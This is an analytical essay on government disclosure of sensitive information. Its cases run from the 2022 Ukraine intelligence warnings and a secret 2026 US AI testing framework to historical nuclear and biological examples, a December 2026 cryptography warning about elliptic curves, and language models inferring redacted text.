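| 17 February | Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council which steps Russia would take, from an invented pretext to air strikes and a ground attack | Each step, if it happened |
| 18 February | Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade and would attack Kyiv | Only the outcome |

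The officials knew that the faulty intelligence on Iraq had made their claims harder to believe. When a State Department spokesman announced the plan for a fake video, a reporter asked repeatedly for evidence, but the spokesman only repeated the announcement. At the Security Council, Blinken admitted that earlier intelligence had proved wrong, but said that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one."

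That was a better argument than it may sound. If Blinken was wrong, Russia would not invade, and he would look foolish within weeks. He was also asking other countries to prepare, not to fight. Powell's claims could be settled only after an invasion of Iraq, and if they were wrong, it would be too late to undo the invasion.

Several allies still doubted the warnings. The French and German governments disagreed with the warnings about Putin's intentions, though they could see the Russian troops and their intelligence services did not seriously dispute the numbers. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said French analysts had expected an invasion to be so damaging to Russia that it would choose another course. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the war began and had to leave by road.

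France and Germany had received more information than the public, so secrecy does not fully explain their doubts. Some European officials complained that the Americans had shared conclusions but little of the underlying material. More of it might not have persuaded them, because the French analysts had a sensible theory of what a rational Russian leader would do. They correctly expected an invasion to harm Russia, but they wrongly assumed this would deter Putin.

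Zelensky had different reasons for resisting the warnings. On 28 January he complained that they were causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. His officials wanted more detail, more weapons, and sanctions before an attack rather than after it. Even if he believed a warning, repeating it would drive away investors and might cause citizens to flee before any Russian soldier had crossed the border.

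### What the warnings achieved

The administration hoped to deter Russia, unite its allies and discredit Russia's excuses for war. It failed to deter Russia, which invaded on 24 February. Ofek Riemer, an Israeli scholar who studies the disclosure of intelligence, reached the same conclusion that year. Jones thinks that releasing declassified intelligence has limited power to stop an adversary from acting.

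The case doesn't prove that disclosure can never deter. In December Biden had ruled out sending American troops to defend Ukraine, so when Putin learned that Washington knew his plans, he also knew it would not fight to stop them. The releases might have embarrassed him, but they did not make the invasion much harder. Some officials suggested that the releases had delayed it, which is possible, but nobody outside the Kremlin can say what the original timetable was.

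Allies united after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Within a week, the United States, the European Union and Britain had frozen a large part of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Germany had reversed its policy of not sending weapons to Ukraine. Months of private briefings beforehand had given officials time to draft sanctions, which probably made the response faster than in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea with soldiers in unmarked uniforms and denied that they were Russian.

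Judging by when each country acted, the secret intelligence seems to have helped willing allies prepare, but it took the invasion to persuade the doubters. The governments that acted most boldly before the invasion were those that already feared Russia. Britain began flying anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January, and Poland and the Baltic states also promised weapons. Germany offered 5,000 helmets and changed its policy only after the attack, when it no longer had to rely on others' claims about what Russia intended.

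Ordinary Europeans were less sceptical than some of their governments. In a seven-country poll by the European Council on Foreign Relations in late January 2022, most people in every country except Finland expected Russia to invade that year. The poll doesn't show whether they believed American officials or drew their own conclusions from satellite images and videos of tanks on trains.

The third aim is the hardest to judge. The elaborate video with actors never appeared, perhaps because the announcement made it useless, but perhaps because Russia had only considered making it or the intelligence was wrong. A prediction that prevents an event looks the same as a false one, so a government that exposes a plot early enough may never get credit for stopping it.

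Cruder fakes did appear. On 18 February the leaders of Russia's proxies in eastern Ukraine announced an emergency evacuation in videos whose metadata showed that they had been recorded two days earlier. Independent investigators quickly debunked other clips of supposed Ukrainian attacks. Journalists were looking for fakes partly because American officials had told them to. Few Western governments or newspapers took the Russian pretexts seriously, though many would probably have rejected them without the American warnings. The warnings apparently achieved little inside Russia. In March about four in five Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they supported the "special military operation", although people may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they oppose a war while it is being fought.

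At the UN General Assembly on 2 March, 141 countries condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and 35 abstained, including China and India. According to *The New York Times*, American officials had also shown some of the intelligence to Chinese officials over three months, hoping that China would restrain Putin, but the Chinese officials passed at least some of it to Moscow.

It is hard to tell which of these results the disclosures caused. The invasion was large and obvious, Ukraine resisted better than almost anyone expected, and Zelensky proved very persuasive. Any of these could explain much of the support that followed. There is also no otherwise similar case in which Washington kept quiet. The closest comparison, Crimea, differed in the size of the attack and in what Europeans already thought of Putin.

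The disclosures harmed intelligence gathering to a degree that outsiders can't measure. Jones points out that each declassified report identifies a person or organisation that the United States is spying on, which lets the target improve its security. He worked from public Western sources, so his study can show that the risk exists but not how many intelligence sources were lost. He doubts that such releases will become routine, but expects governments to keep using them occasionally.

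American intelligence correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but some American officials had also warned that Kyiv could fall within days, and it did not. An ally that believed every American assessment because the invasion prediction was right might have decided that sending weapons was pointless.

### An AI testing framework that few people have read

In AI, the United States is asking others to trust a set of rules rather than a claim about a rival. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to create, among other things, a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

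The second was a voluntary framework for the companies that make the models. A company could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

Officials finished the framework around the end of July and decided not to publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August the White House briefed a small group of companies, which also included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to TechCentral.ie. An unnamed official conceded that the text was unclassified but told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The nonprofit Protect Democracy later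 cited this remark to a judge.

Some of the framework's contents leaked, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects what journalists learned from people briefed on it. The framework covers only closed models, not those that anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with restricted access for the company's own employees and a log of each use. The framework apparently does not clearly define which capabilities are advanced or dangerous enough to bring a model within its scope.

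Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

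The government produced 132 pages in mid-September, but they settled little. Marcus (2026) qualified his own headline, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, with the words "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

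| Records withheld | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages, dated 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| A draft of the executive order, seven pages, dated 24 May | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

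The case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages. A hacker could use a list of the organisations that hold an unreleased model to work out where to look for it, and the companies had supplied the names in confidence. Keeping the tests secret is a weaker reason to hide the framework, because the order already puts the tests in a separate classified process.

The government's use of the national security exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the exemption protects only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the document, or part of it, after the remark, which American rules sometimes allow. The claim of privilege is also difficult, because courts generally let agencies withhold their deliberations but not the policy they finally adopt. The government has also claimed the separate privilege for presidential communications, which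 can cover more. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims.

The draft order is an odd record to offer of the framework's legal basis, because it predates the signed order by nine days and nobody outside the government can read it. Even a legislator who accepts that the security details must stay secret cannot find out why officials believe they have the power to run the framework.

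### What the critics want published

In September, a coalition of more than two dozen organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked for the framework. They wrote in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions but had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress could not write sensible law on AI testing without seeing how the executive branch already does it.

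Secrecy itself strengthens their argument about competition. A company that has read the rules can plan a product launch around them, while a smaller rival that hasn't seen them cannot. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the government's briefings. Excluding open models from the review reduces the harm to companies that make only open models, but not to a small company with a closed model.

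Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy seems to discourage voluntary participation, since a company can hardly agree to terms it hasn't seen. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described industry fears that companies left out of the briefing would stay out of the reviews.

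Critics also doubt that the rules are voluntary for the companies that have seen them. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order, which led Anthropic to suspend two of its models worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but by then OpenAI had agreed to limit the release of a new model at the government's request. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events turned the framework into a licensing system in practice. He warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that outsiders could not tell if it had.

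The withheld messages provide some support for Conner. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was approving trusted partners for more than a month before the framework was finished. The companies were evidently willing to follow the practice before it had a final text. They could see what had happened to Anthropic, and that may have been all the information they needed.

### May companies share their models with allied governments?

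Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most advanced models, often before release. It is one of the few places where an American ally can check an American company's claims for itself. The framework could help or hinder that work, depending on whether the institute counts as a trusted partner and how long it has to wait.

Allies had reason to worry even before the framework existed. In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was keeping the most powerful models from its allies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that when officials finished the framework a month later, it was still unclear whether any foreign government could qualify for early access. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

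In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing *The Telegraph*, reported that the administration changed its mind about two weeks later. The White House did not immediately comment.

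The reversal permits the sharing for now, but the rule remains unclear. The order lets the government see a model before "other trusted partners" do. That could mean Britain must wait until the government has had access, or it could only describe what a company may choose to offer. On 13 October, after the reversal, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters that the unpublished framework had left unclear. In August, US senators had asked for public standards on access by foreign nationals, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

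British officials can work with an informal permission, as they do in many dealings with Washington, but they can't easily build a testing programme on it. The permission changed twice in a month, and they have no text to point to if it changes again, so in this respect they know less about the American rules than Meta does.

### Can an unpublished rule become an international norm?

Nuclear export controls offer a partial precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a small group of countries that sold nuclear technology met secretly in London to agree on guidelines for what they would refuse to sell. Every member had the guidelines, so the group could follow them without making them public. But many countries outside the group suspected it was a cartel. The IAEA published the guidelines in 1978 at the group's request, and some governments that have never belonged to the group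 have since promised to follow them.

Secrecy probably helped the suppliers agree on the London guidelines, but it did not help the guidelines spread. The American framework is at an earlier stage than the guidelines were, because there is no public sign that any other government has agreed to it or even has a copy.

Other governments could still copy parts of the published order. South Korea or France, for example, could decide that its own companies should hand over new models 30 days before release. But it could not copy the threshold at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need a review, which is classified, or the terms that protect a company's secrets, which are in the framework. Two governments that each adopted "the American approach" might therefore test different models in different ways. Companies would face both sets of rules, and neither government could easily rely on the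 other's results.

Publishing the seven pages with the sensitive passages blacked out would show other countries most of what they needed to copy. The tests and the names of the trusted partners could stay secret, and even the coalition of critics would probably accept that. Until the pages are published, foreign governments have to infer the rule from what the United States does. The easiest rule to infer from the events of September is that a country's own officials should see its companies' models first. China could adopt that rule without reading the framework, and doing so would not assure anyone abroad that a Chinese model was safe.

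## Whether rivals gain from public warnings and statements

Foreign governments can infer American policy from what Washington does in public. Their analysts also study speeches, warnings and technical advice, and sometimes learn more than the speaker intended. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, the harm from a statement depends on what the analysts would have found out anyway. But even a country whose spies already have the information may learn from a public statement which parts of it to believe.

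### The official history of the atomic bomb

The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth began writing his report on the Manhattan Project in 1944, and the government released it on 12 August 1945. General Groves wanted it partly as a guide to what employees could discuss, but Smyth also wrote it for the public. "The ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens," he wrote in the preface, and he thought they needed to understand atomic energy to decide what to do about it.

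The project's rules allowed a passage in the report if competent scientists already knew its contents, or could deduce them once they knew that the bomb had worked. The rules also allowed it if about 15 scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover the same thing within a year. These are sensible tests of whether a rival would have learned a fact anyway, but they apply to each fact separately. A rival also gains from seeing the facts that turned out to matter collected in one book.

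Smyth left out implosion, the technique the Nagasaki bomb used to squeeze plutonium with explosives. He also said little about the project's chemistry and metallurgy, and did not explain how engineers made the fine barriers that separated one kind of uranium from another.

Soviet publishers had a Russian translation of the Smyth Report in type by November 1945 and printed about 30,000 copies early in 1946. Soviet spies had already supplied the plutonium bomb's design, but only a few people were allowed to see the stolen documents. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, could not tell most of his colleagues where some of his ideas came from, but he could give the report to any engineer. The report also confirmed which ways of making bomb material had worked, which helped him trust what the spies had sent.

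Deleting one sentence seems to have drawn Soviet attention to it. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen by-product had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, by absorbing the neutrons that kept them running. Princeton University Press's edition, published a month later, omitted the sentence. Arnold Kramish, an American analyst of the Soviet programme, noticed that the Russian translation included it. Somebody in Moscow had probably compared the two editions, and the deletion would have shown that the sentence was important.

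The report gave Americans a shared set of facts for the debate over civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress settled in 1946. Publication probably did more good than harm, since Americans had no other source for these facts and the Soviet Union had several. But Groves deserves little credit for that judgement, because he did not know how much the spies had already taken. If the spies had failed, the report would have helped the Soviet Union much more.

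### Physicists who stopped publishing

A rival can also learn from silence. In 1940 American physicists began withholding their papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes an atomic bomb possible. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery he had made with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own.

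Flyorov found no response. He also found that the American journals had stopped printing work on fission and that the best-known researchers in the field had apparently gone quiet. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and he wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet effort.

Flyorov's letter probably did not start the Soviet programme. His deduction was correct, but his government had better evidence from its spies, who had obtained British reports on the feasibility of a bomb in the autumn of 1941. In September 1942, the government ordered work on uranium to resume.

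The silence also concealed a more useful finding, that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and is therefore a good material for a reactor. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish the measurement that showed this. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption in 1941 and got a discouraging result, probably because his graphite was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since some German scientists suspected the impurities and thought purer graphite would be too expensive.

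Flyorov could infer from the gap in published fission research that a programme existed, but not what Fermi's number was. He noticed the gap because it was so complete, and a few harmless papers might have hidden it. An AI company that abruptly stopped publishing on one kind of training would give its competitors a similar clue.

### The al-Qaeda memo

In late 2001, Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It held a memo from April 1999 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, discussed chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that they had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make.

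American officials had been saying so. In November 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill at least half the people in a city the size of Washington. After the memo, al-Qaeda hired a Pakistani microbiologist to look for bacteria and equipment, and it set up a laboratory near Kandahar. The group does not appear to have made a usable weapon before the United States invaded Afghanistan.

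Al-Qaeda could have learned the facts elsewhere. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and newspapers around the world had reported on its interest in germs. Bostrom calls this kind of danger an attention hazard, because a warning can do harm by drawing attention to information that was already available. The warnings also understated how hard it is to make biological weapons well, which may have made the weapons more attractive. Aum had discovered this difficulty when its own anthrax failed.

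The memo is only one document, and al-Zawahiri may have been trying to persuade a colleague to spend money. It is still unusually direct evidence, because researchers rarely get to read an adversary's account of why it became interested in a weapon.

The warnings did help produce a national stockpile of medicines, which the government created in 1999 and drew on when someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was an American biodefence scientist, who would not have needed the warnings to think of using anthrax. Officials could probably have got the money for the stockpile without telling television audiences that the weapons were easy to make.

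### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists feared that it could spread widely among people, animals and plants.

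They thought building one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to attempt it and funders not to pay for it, and they published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining why. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs.

Publishing was easier to justify here than in Cohen's case, because the people most likely to create the danger were also those who needed the warning. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell. Scientists had discussed the goal openly for years, and without a warning they would have kept working towards it unaware of the risk. Terrorists could not build a mirror bacterium in 2024, and a government would have little use for a weapon that might destroy its own crops.

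The warning still told any future attacker that such a weapon might be possible. Publishing it was a bet that early agreement among scientists to avoid the necessary steps would keep the weapon out of an attacker's reach. The bet looks reasonable, but nobody can judge the result yet, because scientists have given up little by agreeing while mirror cells remain out of reach. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued in *Nature* that mirror cells are too distant to justify broad limits on research. The norm would do little good if it left out the people with the most relevant skills.

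### 2 December 2026: a warning that named no algorithm

The cryptography warning of December 2026 was harder to handle than the warning about mirror life, because the danger already existed and billions of devices needed protection. Websites use public-key cryptography to prove their identity and agree on secret keys. Each site publishes a public key and keeps a matching private key, and the system is safe as long as nobody can calculate the private key from the public one.

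The older method, RSA, probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic curve cryptography uses a different problem and needs smaller keys. The best published attack on P-256, one of its most common curves, takes roughly 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer, far more than any machine can perform. A large enough quantum computer could break both methods, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published post-quantum standards based on other mathematics in 2024.

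People were nervous before the government spoke. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind the new standards, though outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. The same day, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break encryption. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), Chen's list included factoring, discrete logarithms (the kind of problem behind elliptic curves), lattices and Boolean satisfiability. It covered so much of cryptography that a reader could not tell which problem was vulnerable.

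Then, on 2 December, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a separate statement that day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported them in a joint statement, which Paoletto describes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

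The NSA also had to give practical advice, which was more revealing. To act on a warning, engineers need to know what to look for, what to install instead, and what to use in the meantime if the replacement isn't ready. Anyone else who reads the advice can examine what the condemned systems have in common and how they differ from the ones that are still acceptable.

Within hours, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that curves of around 256 bits were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He suspected an attack that works on ordinary computers, because the NSA credited AI companies with the discovery and mentioned no advance in quantum computers.

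| What the NSA advised | What Valsorda took from it | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look for any elliptic curve other than the larger P-384 and P-521 | P-256 is weak | The NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list about a decade ago |
| Look for a signature system called EdDSA, and for pairing-based cryptography | Both are mostly used with curves of around 256 bits | Neither was on the approved list either |
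| Use RSA with 3,072-bit keys, or P-384, where post-quantum systems are not ready | These might be safe for a while | Both were already on an older approved list |
| Accept RSA with 2,048-bit keys in some old systems | RSA is holding up better than P-256 | Some old equipment may support nothing better |
| Accept a hybrid of old and new methods for agreeing on keys | Speed now matters more than the NSA's earlier objection to hybrids | The hybrid is the most widely available option |

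On the same day, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the omission of P-256 was weak evidence, because the NSA had left it out for years. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the guidance did not call the flagged algorithms broken, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems anyway.

This is a good objection to the first three rows of the table, because the NSA would have given much the same advice if P-256 were sound. The fourth row is harder to explain. RSA with 2,048-bit keys is usually estimated to be easier to break than P-256 was supposed to be, so it is odd to tolerate RSA while hunting for P-256. The urgency was also new. Valsorda's reading was therefore a good guess on 2 December, but the old approved list could explain more of the evidence than he acknowledged.

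### 3 to 5 December: confusion and confirmation

The NSA signed both American statements. It wrote one for people who guard military secrets and the other for the general public, but everyone could read both. Some readers thought the statements contradicted each other. According to the summary at the top of *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026), the US government saw no immediate threat but "its own NSA disagrees".

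The different advice suited different audiences. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explained in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years or more. An enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them decades later, which matters to a spy but not to someone ordering books from Amazon. Bellovin agreed with Valsorda that some curves were no longer strong enough. He also took the NSA's continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. A rival could therefore learn from what the NSA still recommended and from what it wanted removed.

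Other experts doubted that much had happened. On the morning of 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Later that day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. It concerned algorithms in current use and was unrelated to Anthropic's paper of 30 November. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer.

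Selective disclosure worked here roughly as its supporters intend. Britain received the evidence in private and could then vouch, as a second government, for a claim that the public could not check. But even Whitehouse's reassurances revealed information. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which he called "the domain of national security". Valsorda had already read the phrase "immediate and widespread" as a hint that an attack was barely practical and very expensive. That would encourage a foreign intelligence service, which can afford expensive attacks.

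The clearest pointer came from Google, which had to give its users a deadline. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, if they use P-256 keys. Visitors to a site that still depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google also encouraged sites to replace their own P-256 keys. It did not say that anyone had broken the P-256 curve, but it could hardly have told website owners which certificates to replace without naming the curve.

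On the same day, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, meaning that an attack is faster than it should be but may still be too slow to use.

By then three signs seemed to point to P-256, but they may not have been independent. Google's engineers could have acted on a private briefing or on the same NSA guidance that Valsorda had read. Schneier's source could have known the secret or been repeating a common guess. An analyst who counted them as three separate confirmations would have been too confident.

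Investors reacted before better evidence was available. Bitcoin, which relies on a different 256-bit curve, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official who felt the need to say that people did not have to hoard food. It describes the new challenge as warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries.

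Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, which the government helped to coordinate. The companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and "exact discovery timelines".

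The dates would help a competitor estimate how capable the unreleased models were and how far ahead their owners might be. They soon became public. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, describes a *New York Times* report of 7 December in which unnamed sources said that Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated it in November.

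The same report supports Valsorda's main inference. The sources said that the weakness was in a weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography and could be exploited without a quantum computer. A curve of around 256 bits fits that description. But neither the government nor the companies had confirmed what the sources said, and Tangermann does not name P-256 or say how bad the weakness is. Nobody had settled whether the weakness also affects Curve25519, another common curve of similar size, which one anonymous source had named.

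### Did officials say too little?

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, thought the government had left too much to guesswork. He complained that NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, had said almost nothing. The most useful technical information came instead from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. As he understood it, the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet and risked losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke.

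NIST (2026) had issued one short statement, late on 3 December. In it, NIST told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography but named no algorithm. NIST also expressed confidence in the new standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian pointed out that this research was apparently the paper of 30 November, so the statement contained nothing about the discoveries that had prompted the alarm.

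Other people gave conflicting accounts. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warnings. Readers had no good way to decide between them. Soghoian feared that a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, would break important systems.

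Advice as broad as Prince's has the advantage of hiding the weak algorithm among the sound ones, but it leaves weak systems in use for longer. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems, of which 300 use the weak curve, and can replace 100 a month. If officials name the curve, the bank can replace all 300 in three months. If they tell it only to replace everything, and it does so in random order, about 210 of the weak systems will still be running after three months. The bank also cannot use RSA as a stopgap if it has to assume that RSA is weak too.

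Leaving out the name probably gave little protection against a capable rival. Valsorda needed only hours and public documents to produce a good guess, and intelligence services employ many people who could do the same. Ordinary administrators, who don't routinely study NSA guidance, were more likely to remain confused. Officials could have named P-256 on 2 December, as Google effectively did a day later, with little extra harm.

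It would have been riskier to describe the attack. int08h asks what an attacker needs besides the public key, and each possible answer would help both sides:

| What the attack needs | How defenders could respond | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Many signatures made with one key | Change keys more often | Look for a pattern across signatures |
| A huge calculation done once for a particular curve | Move to another curve | Invest in the same calculation |
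| Nothing else | Abandon every curve of that kind | The public key alone is enough |

Defenders don't need most of this, because replacing the curve protects new messages in all three cases, but an attacker would find it very useful. The companies therefore had a much better reason to withhold the method than the government had to withhold the name.

Even without the method, a rival learned that an attack existed, that AI had found it, and roughly where to look. Suppose a foreign laboratory has ten promising families of algorithm to investigate and needs a month for each. The hint could let it start with the right one and finish in one month instead of an average of five and a half. The laboratory's government would also know which recorded messages to keep.

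Whether the warning was worth this depends on how soon others would have found the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries making similar discoveries. If OpenAI made its discovery without knowing about Anthropic's, that is good evidence that a third laboratory could too. If OpenAI searched because it had heard there was something to find, the case suggests instead that a hint is valuable. The companies' word "separately" favours the first reading, though the newspaper's "replicate" leaves room for the second.

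The warning also helped the rivals' own defenders. China's national standard, SM2, normally uses a 256-bit curve. If the weakness extends to it, the NSA has given up a chance to read some Chinese messages in order to protect American ones. Soghoian wonders whether the agency had already found the weakness and kept it secret to exploit it, but only people with access to classified information could say. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether to reveal such flaws. The government has a process for this, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics.

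### Can language models put the fragments together?

Valsorda combined items that were each fairly harmless: a list of algorithms, a footnote about old RSA keys and a change of policy on hybrids. Such inference from fragments has always been possible, but it needs an expert with time to spare. Language models might greatly reduce the expertise and time required.

In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) applies the argument to documents that governments release with passages blacked out. Klein, who formerly chaired the board that oversees privacy in American counterterrorism, points out that language models learn by predicting missing text, and redacted documents contain a lot of it. The words around a blacked-out passage give the model context, and the size of the blacked-out area shows roughly how long the hidden text is.

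A rival could also train a model on stolen documents, earlier releases and public studies of American intelligence. If the training data included both the redacted and full versions of the same document, the model could learn what officials tend to hide and how they write about it. Most of its guesses about redacted text might be wrong, but an analyst could discard the bad ones, and a model can read far more pages than any team of analysts. A document that seems safe to release now also has to remain safe against the models available in ten years.

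Klein considers several defences, and most would make the documents less convincing. Canadian oversight bodies replace some secret passages with a short description in square brackets. This hides the length of the passages, but readers see a slightly different text instead of the original with gaps. A government could publish only a summary, but the public would have even less reason to trust it. American officials would face this choice if they released their seven-page framework for testing AI models. Black boxes would show both critics and China how much was missing.

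Klein makes an argument about what models could do but does not test any. No one seems to have published measurements of how well models recover secrets from redacted government documents, or how much analysts' time they save. The closest human precedent is the Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967, in which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. They produced a credible design after about three person-years, and chose implosion, the method Smyth had left out.

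Researchers have measured some related abilities of language models. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. The models could sometimes identify the city as Paris, although no single training example revealed it. They were unreliable on harder tasks. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 could guess personal details, such as where someone lived, with about 85 percent accuracy from ordinary Reddit comments, at an estimated hundredth of the cost of human investigators.

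By contrast, *Anonymity at Risk?* (Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues, 2023) found that even the best models it tested mostly failed to identify people in Swiss court rulings after the courts had removed their names. All three studies used models that are now far out of date, so their results are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what a rival can do today.

None of this shows that cheaper inference would have changed much in December 2026. The governments that would gain most from a weak curve already employ cryptographers as good as Valsorda. A cheap model would help a smaller country or a criminal group more, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that moderately skilled attackers gain most from published knowledge.

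Governments could measure the risk themselves, since they know what they redacted. Before releasing a document, an agency could give the redacted version to the best available models and count how many of the hidden passages they guess correctly. Outsiders could run a similar test on documents that agencies have released twice, first with many redactions and later with fewer. They would have to make sure the model had not been trained on the fuller version, because it might then reproduce the hidden text from its training data instead of inferring it.
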